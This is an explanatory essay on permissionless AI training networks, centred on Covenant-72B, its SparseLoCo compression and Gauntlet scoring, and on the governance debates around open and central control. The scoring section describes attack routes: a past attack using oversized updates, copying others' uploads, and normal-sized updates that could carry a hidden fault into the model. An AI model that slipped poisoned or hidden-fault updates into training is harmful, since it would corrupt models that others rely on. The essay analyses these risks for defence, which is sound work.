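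Something like this may have happened in 2025. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss, trained it to perform malicious tasks as a test, and released it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Those models may have been safe, but OpenAI's caution did nothing to ensure it.

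How strongly the curse applies to an open network depends on how many parties can release or alter a model on their own, not on how many contribute to it. No single contributor to Covenant-72B could do either during training, but anyone who downloaded the finished weights could alter them. In a Protocol Model that worked as Long intends, nobody could release the model alone and changes would need collective approval. Majority voting is one of the remedies that Bostrom and colleagues propose, so the curse is a weak objection to a single network of this kind. It is a much stronger objection to a world with many networks, where anyone unhappy with one network's rules can start another.

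Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act may be biased, because people who thought the action was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to take it. Similarly, someone who thinks a model is too dangerous to build is unlikely to contribute computers to it or buy its tokens.

Agreement is also easier among a few developers than across a public network, which has no chief executive to offer its support. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk supported him, according to The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026).

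### The same arithmetic for good actions

The formula applies to beneficial actions as well as harmful ones. Suppose that evidence of a hidden fault in a widely used model ought to be published, but each group holding it has only a 5% chance of recognizing this. The chance that the evidence comes out is 5% if a single company holds it and 92% if fifty independent groups do. Requiring more approvals can also block beneficial releases. If a release needs approval from three bodies, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, 14% of beneficial releases will be blocked.

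Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their advice to defer to the group. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* centres its case against them on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier generations may have been too deferential for other reasons.

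Irreversibility somewhat supports their side, because a company that wrongly withholds a useful model can usually release it later. But this assumes someone will be free to correct the mistake. Bostrom himself warns that a world government could become a "single point of failure", because if a harmful ideology captured it, the government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. A few labs under one powerful regulator could fail similarly, since a government with the power to withdraw models for good reasons could also use it for bad ones. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post about the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, raises the concern that an increasingly authoritarian government would use its influence over releases to shape how models describe the world.

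Bengio's answer is international oversight, which would put the regulators under some scrutiny as well, but little of it exists yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that most risk management was still voluntary and that policymakers had limited information about how companies test their models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models in the summer of 2026 but decided not to publish it, so the public can't see what the government checks the labs for.

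## Positions between the two

One middle position is that AI should come from a named developer whom a government can question, and that this developer should publish its work. Several research teams already operate this way. Other writers combine parts of the two cases differently and disagree mostly about which decisions need a central authority.

### Publishing everything but choosing who takes part

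Two Swiss technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. On the Swiss AI Initiative's home page for the project, *Apertus*, they promise to document the training data, code, weights, methods and alignment principles (the rules for how the model should behave) in enough detail for others to reproduce the work. They also promise to respect opt-outs and remove personal information. A newspaper that refuses to let AI developers use its articles can search Apertus's training data for them, but it has to trust a closed lab to leave them out.

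An older version of the Swiss AI Initiative's *APERTVS.ai* home page went further and described the model as "built to meet EU AI Act requirements". A regulator who doubted this claim would know which institutions to ask.

Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, releases its Olmo models with their weights, training data, code, training logs and many versions saved during training. Researchers can use the saved versions to find out roughly when a model developed an unwanted behavior and what it was training on at the time. Members of Marin, a project that began at Stanford, publicly describe each experiment before they run it, then post the code and results, including the failures. Outsiders can suggest experiments and submit code, which makes Marin the closest to an open network, but the maintainers decide what to run.

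Apertus comes in two main sizes, with 8 and 70 billion weights. The larger is about as big as Covenant-72B, so a public consortium matched the scale of the largest permissionless run without letting strangers take part. The Swiss AI Initiative calls both sizes competitive with the best open models of similar size, but this comparison excludes the much larger frontier models. Ibrahim (2026), in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, reports four million downloads and some real-world uses, such as in-house translation in Ticino with a fine-tuned version. Ibrahim also reports weaknesses on key tasks that limit the model's competitiveness. Version 1.5 has since added reasoning, longer context and input other than text.

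These teams accept the advocates' case for inspection but reject anonymous training and tokens. They have no solution to the problem that nobody can recall published weights. They give up more control than Meta does, because outsiders also get the data and code needed to build a version without the safeguards. This loss of control is easier to accept while the models are well behind the labs' best. If Apertus caught up, the consortium's principles would conflict with the case for waiting, and it would have to decide whether to keep publishing everything.

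### Open access with a worldwide brake

In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023) describes polls he ran about technologies too dangerous to make available to everyone. He asked whether people would rather let one party monopolise such a technology or delay it by ten years. Respondents overwhelmingly chose delay on all three platforms he used, whichever of three candidates he named as the monopolist. The result surprised him, and he worries that people underestimate the harm of delay. Most respondents presumably follow him online, so the wider public might answer differently.

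Buterin, who co-founded the public blockchain Ethereum, shares the dislike of concentrated power found among supporters of permissionless networks, but he has also outlined a way to shut down most of the world's AI hardware.

Buterin's general view is called d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It calls for speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and that don't require giving more power to a central authority. His examples include cleaner indoor air, vaccines that any modern hospital could make, and secure software. Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that democratic and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy, and that when attack is easy, people fight until the strongest party rules.

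He therefore criticises enthusiasts for "decentralized AI", who he thinks focus too little on defence. Spreading a dangerous ability widely may stop one group from ruling everyone, but it leaves a constant risk of catastrophe and gives somebody the chance to pose as a protector and then stay in charge. He is equally unhappy with centralised protection, because the centre can be the source of the danger. His example is Covid, which he thinks government-funded research may have caused. He also cites, as a warning, the scenario from Bostrom's paper in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and sound for machines to monitor.

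He found the criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They said that building defences would be fine if there were fifty years to do it, but that superintelligence might be only a few years away. He gave two answers.

One is liability. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does, and because developers would then want to sell products that don't get their customers sued. Some users are poor or anonymous, so he would extend liability to the companies that offer AI as a service and to those that build it. He also suggests making the owners of hijacked equipment liable. If an AI hacked a laboratory's machines and used them to make a virus, the laboratory would be partly responsible, which would give it a strong reason to secure its machines.

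The other is a hardware pause, which he would support only if liability rules seemed too weak. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only if it received three signatures every week. Each signature would come from a different major international body, and at least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would authorise all machines or none, so the signatories could not keep one country's data centres running while shutting down another's.

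Buterin can distrust central authority and still propose a global one because its signatories could stop the whole industry but couldn't choose who wins in it. However, each signatory would have a veto, so one mistaken refusal would stop every machine the scheme covers. The scheme exempts consumer computers, so a network of home machines could keep training, though with a small share of the world's computing power. He calls both measures temporary because he expects that what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

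Buterin also disagrees with Long about how to pay for open work. Long would charge for access to the model and keep the full weights from everyone. Buterin would rather fund open projects as public goods, and his latest proposal for this is "deep funding". Jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third and by how much, because people are bad at judging a project's value to all humanity. Competing AI models then answer thousands of similar questions that the jurors never see, and the mechanism combines the models in the proportions that best match the jurors' answers. This might work well for software that a few people maintain, but frontier training costs far more, and Buterin doesn't propose deep funding for it.

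### The argument over Plan C

Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, wants a global pause on AI development, preferably for decades. If governments can't agree on one, he would fall back on his "Plan C". Companies that take alignment (making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend) seriously would build up a lead over the rest. They would then pause together for as long as that lead allowed, use their almost superintelligent models for safety research, and release the result just before a less careful rival caught up. SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is Alexander's name for the view that these companies should stop immediately and their employees should resign, whatever their rivals do.

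In *Contra Scott on SURA*, a reply from late November, Buterin (2026) argues with only "medium confidence" that Plan C amounts in practice to the cruder view that America should build powerful AI before its enemies do. He draws on an old essay in which Alexander praised logical debate as a weapon that works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin objects that racing to get ahead is likewise open to anyone who feels sure of being the good side. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) also reports his view that labs following the plan could come to see one another's progress as a threat and end up racing each other.

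Alexander accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but he denied that the better side should then give up, just as he would not ask Ukraine to surrender because war is evil. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes this and offers a different comparison. Suppose Mexico's government learns that drug cartels are preparing a coup, and that a militia plans to seize power first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. If the government stopped the cartels, it would hardly reward the militia.

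The two comparisons differ in whether anyone has authority over both rivals. No government could disarm both armies in Ukraine, whereas Mexico's government could arrest both militias. Plan C is easier to defend if no such authority can be set up in time. The hardware pause was an attempt to design one, and it would apply to careful and careless labs alike.

EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarises Buterin's alternatives as public access to models, widely distributed defences, oversight across borders and cryptographic checks, which are mathematical proofs that let outsiders confirm a claim without trusting whoever makes it. Buterin is sympathetic to open-weight labs in China and elsewhere because their models reduce the closed labs' advantage and give other countries defensive tools.

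Buterin also suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights between jurisdictions so that no organisation controlled them all. This would not work for a model whose weights were already public. The proposal probably belongs to the part of his essay where he asks what he would do if he were more worried about superintelligence and more opposed to open weights. If so, he favours open release at today's level of danger and offers the sandbox as an alternative in case the danger grows.

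Like Long's Protocol Model, the sandbox would prevent any single party from holding the complete weights. But in the sandbox, known institutions in known countries would hold the pieces, and officials could ask them to stop. Because there would be only a few institutions, they could collude more easily, but officials could also reach them all faster in an emergency.

His preference for open release has a timing problem. The best open models trail the best closed ones by months, but fitting public buildings with air filters or securing old hospital computers takes years. Unless these defences come first, open access makes attack easier than defence, which is the situation he warns about.

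### Local control within limits

Alex Chalmers, in the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, instead criticises activist groups that want to replace corporate AI with small, community-owned models. He traces their ideas to anarchist thinkers and asks who counts as the community, since a group defined by being "affected by AI" has no boundaries, unlike one defined by geography. He also expects an organised minority to take over, because participatory meetings mostly attract activists, academics and professionals. He adds that separate communities would still need shared computers, technical standards and someone to settle disputes about data. He cites Marx's argument against the anarchist Proudhon that changing who owns production cannot decentralise it if the process itself has to be centralised.

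That charge fits token ownership of a model that one company trains, but it is weaker against a network that actually distributes the training, if such a network can compete.

His own model comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation. In the arrangements that lasted, the people who used the resource made the rules, bore the consequences and noticed violations in the course of their own work. They also had several overlapping ways to enforce the rules, so the arrangement could survive if one failed. In eastern Spain, for example, farmers' associations share out the water in each canal, and a tribunal that meets every Thursday outside Valencia Cathedral settles disputes.

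Chalmers would leave most decisions about how AI is used to institutions with relevant experience. Oncologists, for example, would judge AI in cancer care because they learn what it does by using it. A licensing body could refuse to certify a practice that relied on unsafe tools, and an insurer could charge that practice more. States would handle the few matters that need wider coordination, such as the security of frontier model weights and thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

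In *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Belshaw draws the lesson that decentralisation works only within a framework that can set boundaries and step in when things go wrong. This is a little stronger than the position of Chalmers, who wants a higher tier that supports local rules but opposes a single framework for breaking the labs' power. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) makes a related proposal to use tiers where capabilities are dangerous and otherwise leave control to local stewards, with users free to move elsewhere.

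An advantage of controlling use is that no one has to find the developer. A medical board could forbid doctors to use a model trained by anonymous strangers, just as it could with a lab's product. But it couldn't stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy. One reader objected in a comment that professionals may also have selfish reasons to declare AI unsafe, as taxi drivers would if asked to judge driverless cars. Token networks also fit Ostrom's first condition poorly. Farmers who overuse a canal run short of water themselves, while token-holders can profit from a model that harms other people.

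Chalmers concedes that a few labs will still make and control frontier models, though they will have to satisfy many institutions rather than one regulator.

Christian Catalini, in *Intelligence wants to be free*, is more hopeful about decentralisation but wary of believing in it for its own sake. He worked on Libra, the digital currency that Facebook announced in 2019 and later abandoned. He now calls its ideas about decentralisation naive, and compares regulators' treatment of Libra with the government's current treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI. He thinks advocates often rely on faith in openness without asking what the centralised product does well. He also thinks open systems eventually win, but in a different form from the product they set out to replace. Linux, for example, never won on desktop computers but succeeded later in cloud computing.

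He therefore doubts that decentralised AI will succeed by copying the labs' assistants. He expects it to succeed through specialised data, the software built around models, and companies' own ways of checking results, and he thinks these can match the labs' results. For this to work, open models also have to stay close behind the best, so somebody has to keep publishing them. On this account, it makes little difference whether the publisher is a network, a university or a Chinese company.

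### Alternatives away from the frontier

*Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (Decentralization Research Center, October 2026), by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, reaches a similar view from a survey of existing projects. They interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives and covered nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They conclude that AI development need not end up concentrated, and that the alternatives do not depend on matching the frontier. Chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but Vance-Law and Bligen found working systems everywhere else.

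Many of the interviewees have a stake in the answer, and the systems' builders, including the Ethereum Foundation, wrote the three case studies. This matters little when judging whether such systems exist, but more when judging how well they work, since a system can function and still have few users.

Vance-Law and Bligen also find that most of these alternatives fall outside the safety debate, which concerns a few frontier systems. This is a good reason not to burden a small translation model with rules written for the most dangerous ones, but it also limits what the alternatives can achieve. A hospital that runs its own small model depends less on OpenAI, but this doesn't make OpenAI's next model safer or easier to inspect. Long's claim that open networks would make frontier AI less dangerous depends on having a network that can train at the frontier. Frontier training is one of the two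 areas where the Decentralization Research Center found no working alternative.

### What publication alone provides

Judging by Apertus, Olmo and Marin, a large part of the benefit claimed for networks seems to come simply from publishing, because outsiders can inspect a published model, and keep using it after its developer loses interest, without tokens or anonymous contributors.

Publishing a model doesn't pay for the next one. If Switzerland stopped funding Apertus, the published files would remain, but somebody else would have to find a supercomputer to train a successor. A network that paid its contributors might keep going if people wanted to buy what it made.

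A network might also supply better evidence of how a model was trained. Someone who doubts that Apertus came from its published data would have to repeat much of the training to be sure, and few outsiders could afford that. If participants in a network checked one another's work during training, they could leave a record that a university's files do not contain. The value of that record would depend on what they had checked.

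## How a permissionless training run works and how large such runs are

In the Covenant-72B training run, a validator checked contributors' work by measuring whether each update made the model better at predicting text. The run began on 12 September 2025, according to *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from Covenant AI. Lidin and colleagues published the results in March 2026.

The main engineering problem was slow internet connections. Inside a data centre, chips that train a model together exchange corrections to its weights after every step. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion weights) this way would take 5,000 years over home connections, assuming a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Covenant-72B's contributors therefore exchanged corrections only occasionally and sent only a small part of each.

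### One round of training

Each contributor kept a complete copy of the model on its own machines. A round went like this:

1. Every contributor starts from the same weights and trains its copy for 30 steps on its share of the text. The schedule allows 20 minutes for this.
2. The contributor's software subtracts the new weights from the old ones. The result is the pseudo-gradient, which records how much the 30 steps changed each weight.
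3. The software compresses the pseudo-gradient and uploads it to online storage that the other contributors can read.
4. The validator scores the contributors and selects at most 20 updates.
5. Every contributor downloads the selected updates, averages them and applies the average to the weights from the start of the round. All the copies then match again.

The run took about 6,190 rounds. At roughly 21 minutes each, that comes to three months of uninterrupted training.

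Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, introduced the method for making and combining the updates, which they call SparseLoCo. For each contributor *r*, the calculation is:

Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

*S*ᵣ = *Q*(Top-*k*(β*e*ᵣ + Δᵣ))

new *e*ᵣ = β*e*ᵣ + Δᵣ − *S*ᵣ

new θ = θ − α × (average of *S*ᵣ over the *R* selected contributors)

| Symbol | Meaning | In Covenant-72B |
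|---|---|---|
| θ | The shared weights at the start of a round | 72.7 billion numbers |
| θᵣ | Contributor *r*'s weights after local training | After 30 steps |
| Δᵣ | The pseudo-gradient | One value per weight |
| *e*ᵣ | Changes left unsent in earlier rounds | Starts at zero |
| β | The share of those leftovers that the software keeps | 0.95 |
| Top-*k* | Keeps the *k* largest values in each block, ignoring their sign | 64 of every 4,096 |
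| *Q* | Rounds each kept value to one of a few levels | Four levels, or 2 bits |
| *S*ᵣ | The compressed update that contributor *r* uploads | About 2 gigabytes |
| *R* | The number of updates averaged | At most 20, on average 16.9 |
| α | How far the shared weights move towards the average | 1, later 0.65 |

The leftovers *e*ᵣ keep small but persistent changes from getting lost. Suppose a weight needs to change by 0.3 every round, but only changes above 0.5 rank in the top 64 and get sent. In the first round, the software holds back the 0.3. In the second, it adds 95% of that to the new 0.3 and sends the total, 0.585.

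Sarfi and colleagues compared SparseLoCo with ordinary training on a model of 512 million weights, using eight workers that synchronised every 15 steps. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69, where a lower loss means the model predicts text better. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 when each worker sent about 3% of its values, and 2.74 when it sent about 1.6%, the share that Covenant-72B used. Both results were slightly better than the 2.76 reached by DiLoCo, an older method in which workers also synchronise only occasionally but send every value. Sarfi and colleagues think SparseLoCo did better because the leftovers act as a memory of the direction in which the weights have been moving.

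### How much a contributor has to send

A block of 4,096 values at 32 bits each occupies 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits. SparseLoCo sends only 64 of those values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position in the block (12 bits are enough to number 4,096 positions). The total is 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, about 146 times fewer.

The saving is only 73-fold compared with the 16-bit values that engineers often use in training. Positions take up most of the message. Lidin and colleagues calculate that an ideal code would need about 7.4 bits per position instead of 12, but found that getting close to this took too much extra processing. In the smaller tests, rounding each value to 2 bits gave the same loss as using 32 bits, although rounding to 1 bit ruined the model.

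A full 32-bit pseudo-gradient for all 72.7 billion weights would take up 291 gigabytes, while the compressed version takes up about 2. At 60 megabits per second, uploading the full version would take nearly 11 hours and the compressed one about four and a half minutes, so an ordinary home connection could handle the compressed uploads.

Downloading is harder, because each contributor needs everyone else's updates. With 20 contributors, each one downloads 19 files of 2 gigabytes, or 38 gigabytes per round. Even at 500 megabits per second, this takes ten minutes, and the time grows with every contributor whose update the validator selects.

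These calculations don't match the published timings. Lidin and colleagues report that all communication took an average of 70 seconds per round, on a connection that never exceeded 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. Sarfi and colleagues say the figure comes from a test with a 70-billion-weight model. At those speeds, the upload alone would take 145 seconds, and the upload and download together would take more than twelve minutes. The figures would roughly match if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster, but both papers give megabits.

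The difference affects how efficient the run was. If communication takes 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, the chips are idle 5.5% of the time, but if it takes twelve minutes, they are idle for more than a third of each round. The company's progress report puts the overhead at 6%, so the contributors probably had the shorter wait, on connections faster than the papers suggest.

### How the validator scores an update

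A network that pays strangers for updates has to tell useful ones from junk. Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, developed for an earlier model with 1.2 billion weights. The central test is simple. The validator measures the model's loss on a sample of text, applies one contributor's update to a copy of the model, and measures the loss again:

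score = *L*(θ, *D*) − *L*(θ − *c*Δ, *D*)

Here *L* is the loss, *D* is the sample of text, Δ is the update and *c* sets how strongly the validator applies it. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the contributor scores 0.002. A harmful or meaningless update usually raises the loss and gets a negative score.

Testing every update in every round would take too long, so the validator tests only a few contributors per round (five in the 1.2-billion-weight run). Raw scores also vary a lot between rounds, even for a contributor who does nothing differently. The validator therefore ranks the contributors it has just tested against one another and keeps a running rating for each, like a chess rating.

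A contributor could still score well by copying someone else's upload. To discourage this, the network assigns each contributor particular text to train on, and the validator checks whether the update improves the model more on that text than on text chosen at random. An update trained on the assigned text should pass this check, but there is no reason to expect a copied one to, because it was trained on text assigned to someone else. A contributor whose updates repeatedly help more with random text loses points.

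The validator also runs quick checks on a larger group of contributors. In the earlier run, it checked whether each upload arrived on time and in the right format, and compared a few weights from the contributor's model with its own to see whether the models had diverged. Each failed check cut part of the contributor's score by a quarter.

Before averaging the updates, the software rescales them relative to their median norm (an update's norm is its overall size). Otherwise, one contributor could dominate the average by uploading enormous numbers. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an introduction to the subnet (Bittensor's word for a sub-network) that hosted these runs, describes an earlier attack, on Christmas Day, in which very large values disrupted the entire subnet and kept the developers up for 48 hours. Rescaling limits how far one update can move the model, but an update of normal size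 that improves the score could still carry a hidden fault.

Gauntlet deliberately doesn't check whether contributors followed the standard procedure. They may process extra text or adjust their training settings if that produces a better update. The record therefore shows that an update helped at the time, but not exactly how the contributor made it. Covenant AI acknowledges that it can't count precisely how much text its contributors used, so the run's total of 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text) is an estimate.

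### How good the model was

Lidin and colleagues compared the finished base model with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres: Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and K2, a 65-billion-weight model from the open project LLM360. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
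| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| OpenBookQA (applying science facts) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |

Covenant-72B beat both models on two of the seven tests and lost to both on four. That is respectable, especially since LLaMA-2-70B was trained on nearly twice as much text. But Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are "not fully controlled", because the models differed in their data and training recipes as well as in how their developers connected the computers.

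Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU probably comes more from the choice of training data than from the network. Shortly before the end of pretraining, the model scored 62.5, below both rivals. It gained another 4.6 points in a short final phase on about 14 billion tokens of selected material, including instructions, code and mathematics. Those tokens made up just over 1% of the training text.

A fairer test would train the same model on the same data twice, once in a data centre and once over the internet. Sarfi and colleagues say this would cost too much at 72 billion weights. Their largest such comparison used a model with 2 billion weights and 16 workers. SparseLoCo's loss was 2.36, compared with 2.34 for ordinary training.

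The fine-tuned chat version followed instructions much better than K2's (64.7 against 45.5 on the IFEval test) but did worse at school mathematics problems (63.9 against 79.0). On a test of multi-step reasoning, it scored slightly below the LLaMA-2 chat version that has only 7 billion weights.

The comparison models were also old. When the results appeared, Jack Clark pointed out in issue 449 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that Meta had released LLaMA-2 in 2023. He called Covenant-72B a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024, but "a bit old fashioned in 2026". He counted about 160 chips in the run, compared with the tens or hundreds of thousands used for a frontier model, and concluded that it was a long way from the frontier. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a commercial reason to play down a rival approach, but he has taken this one seriously for years. In April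 2025, he predicted that there would be a distributed training run for a model with 70 to 100 billion weights by that December, when Covenant-72B was under way.

The improvement over earlier joint runs is large. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, scored 32.7 on MMLU. Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model trained on Nous Research's Psyche network, scored 24.2 after its first run. Guessing would score about 25, since each MMLU question has four possible answers. Both projects had approved their contributors in advance, so open participation doesn't seem to explain the low scores.

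### What stayed central or expensive

Anyone could join Covenant-72B without permission, but a competitive contributor needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. Every contributor has to hold the whole model. The weights alone take up 291 gigabytes at 32 bits each, and the standard training method stores two more numbers for each weight, bringing the total to nearly 900 gigabytes. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* points out more generally that training on complete copies of a model requires servers with several powerful chips, which few people own.

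The payment rules also favour large contributors. In the 2025 version of Gauntlet, rewards rise with the square of the score, so someone with ten chips earns more by registering them as one strong contributor than as ten weak ones. Learn Bittensor warns newcomers that anyone who runs the standard software without improving it will lose their place. In each round of Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 contributors submitted updates and the validator selected 16.9, so nearly a third of the submitted work was not used. This surplus is partly intentional, because it lets a new contributor replace one that drops out.

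Some developers are trying to lower the entry requirement by splitting the model, as Pluralis did. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, divide a model into blocks that workers can train separately, each block with its own training objective. In their main experiment, the active worker needed only a few gigabytes of memory, and the model's loss came within about 3% of that of a normally trained model. But the model was small and predicted Wikipedia text one byte at a time, and most tests ran on a single machine. It isn't yet clear that the approach would work for a model the size of Covenant-72B.

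All the updates passed through Cloudflare, a cloud company. Each contributor opened a storage account there and posted the access details on the blockchain. Contributors therefore didn't have to connect to one another directly, and every upload had a reliable time stamp. But the run also depended on one company. If Cloudflare had closed the accounts, training could not have continued until the contributors had another way to exchange updates.

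The validator had even more influence. Bittensor allows several validators, but in the 2025 design the one with the largest stake supplied both the list of selected contributors and the saved copies of the model that newcomers started from. Covenant AI describes the same role in the 72-billion-weight run and reports that the validator sometimes ran out of memory, which could put contributors out of sync. Contributors could look up the score of a rejected update, but Lidin and colleagues don't name the validator's operator, so their paper doesn't show whom to ask about the reason for the rejection.

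The project team also made the important training decisions. When fewer contributors joined than planned, it held the learning rate (the size of each training step) constant for 13,500 steps so that the run could reach its target. When progress later stalled, it reduced α from 1 to 0.65. Contributors could run whatever software they liked, but if they ignored such a change, their copy of the model would drift from the validator's and they would lose rewards. Gauntlet thus rewarded good work and also enforced the team's recipe, so the team didn't need the power to give contributors orders. At the end, the team did the instruction training itself, outside the network, on about 14.8 billion tokens.

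A permissionless run therefore opened up the supply of computing power much more than control over training. A later network could open up control too, by letting contributors vote on the training recipe or share the validator's job. Lidin and colleagues suggested in 2025 that even the list of selected contributors could be decentralised in future versions.

### How large these runs are

A standard estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For Covenant-72B this gives

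6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

The same formula gives a rough comparison with other runs. The team built Gauntlet for Templar-1B, a model with 1.2 billion weights. Lidin and colleagues believed its pretraining run was the first that was truly permissionless.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | 1.2 billion | 0.1–0.2 trillion | About 10²¹ | Anyone |
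| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved contributors |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with the hardware |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | Meta only |

The table omits some earlier projects. On another Bittensor subnet in 2024, participants trained models of up to 14 billion weights, but they competed with separate models instead of building one together. In 2025, contributors to Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 worked together on a model with 32 billion weights, but they started from an existing model and trained it further with reinforcement learning.

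In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised pretraining runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which was still training at the time, falls within the range Epoch AI gave for those runs. The gap was shrinking, because decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020 and frontier runs about 5-fold. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would match frontier runs after roughly five and a half years, in 2031. Epoch AI therefore doesn't expect them to catch up this decade, which matters to governments that hope to monitor AI through large data centres.

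Epoch AI doesn't expect slow connections to stop these networks. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the known ways to reduce communication, and developers could combine several more. But adding contributors makes training less efficient. In tests by Sarfi and colleagues with 50 steps between exchanges, SparseLoCo's best loss rose from 2.78 with eight workers to 2.88 with 32, while ordinary training stayed at 2.69. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a DiLoCo network of 10,000 contributors would need six times as much computation as a data centre to get the same result.

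The harder problem is getting enough computers. At the peak rate Epoch AI gives for Folding@home, the volunteer project that Long cites, 100 days of training would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, around 40 times Covenant-72B's total and similar to what GPT-4 needed. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin, about $30 billion, could perform around 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough to train a frontier model in late 2025. But Bitcoin pays its miners in a currency many people already want to buy, while a training network has to create demand for its token or its model.

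Epoch AI may have overestimated the Covenant-72B network's computing power. It estimated a useful rate of 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. At that rate, the entire run would have taken six days. The published batch size, round length and number of contributors imply a rate nearer 7 × 10¹⁶, which would make the network about 4,000 times slower than the data centre. The comparison of total computation doesn't depend on this figure, but the networks may need to gather more hardware than Epoch AI's estimate suggests.

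To stay on the 20-fold trend, somebody would have to complete a run of about 10²⁵ operations roughly a year after Covenant-72B. One team has announced something close. After the 72-billion-weight run ended, the subnet paused joint training and held a contest for the most efficient training code, according to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*. Covenant AI quarrelled with Bittensor and left in April 2026, and The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reported that its founder promised to continue the training work elsewhere. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that a new team took over the subnet and announced a one-trillion-weight run for that May.

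If that model used all its weights for every token and trained on as much text as Covenant-72B, the run would take 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. With the same compression, each contributor would upload 27 gigabytes per round, which would take an hour at 60 megabits per second. The weights alone would fill 4,000 gigabytes, so contributors would need far larger machines than for Covenant-72B, or the team would have to split the model among contributors.

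The gap also depends on how much computation a frontier model needs. If 10²⁶ operations were enough, for example, that would be only about 210 times what Covenant-72B used.

The lab's saving might come from better algorithms. If so, even a network that gathered 210 times as much computing power would still fall short unless its developers found equally good methods. Outsiders can't read the methods that a lab keeps secret, although anyone, including a lab, can read how SparseLoCo works.

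## What outsiders can verify, and what hostile contributors can do

Only the contributors to Covenant-72B know what their own machines did with SparseLoCo. Before relying on a public training record, outsiders need to know which parts other people can check. The record might support separate claims about who contributed, what computation they did, which data they used, and how the finished model behaves.

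### What a ledger can show

A blockchain preserves statements well, and contributors sign each one with a private key. Model updates are too large to store on the blockchain, but a network can record a hash of each one, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing a single number in the file gives a completely different hash, so a contributor can't replace the file later without being noticed.

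| Claim | What a ledger can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who contributed | The holder of a certain key submitted something at a certain time | Who the holder is, and whether one person holds many keys |
| What computation they did | The contributor committed to one particular result | Whether the result is correct |
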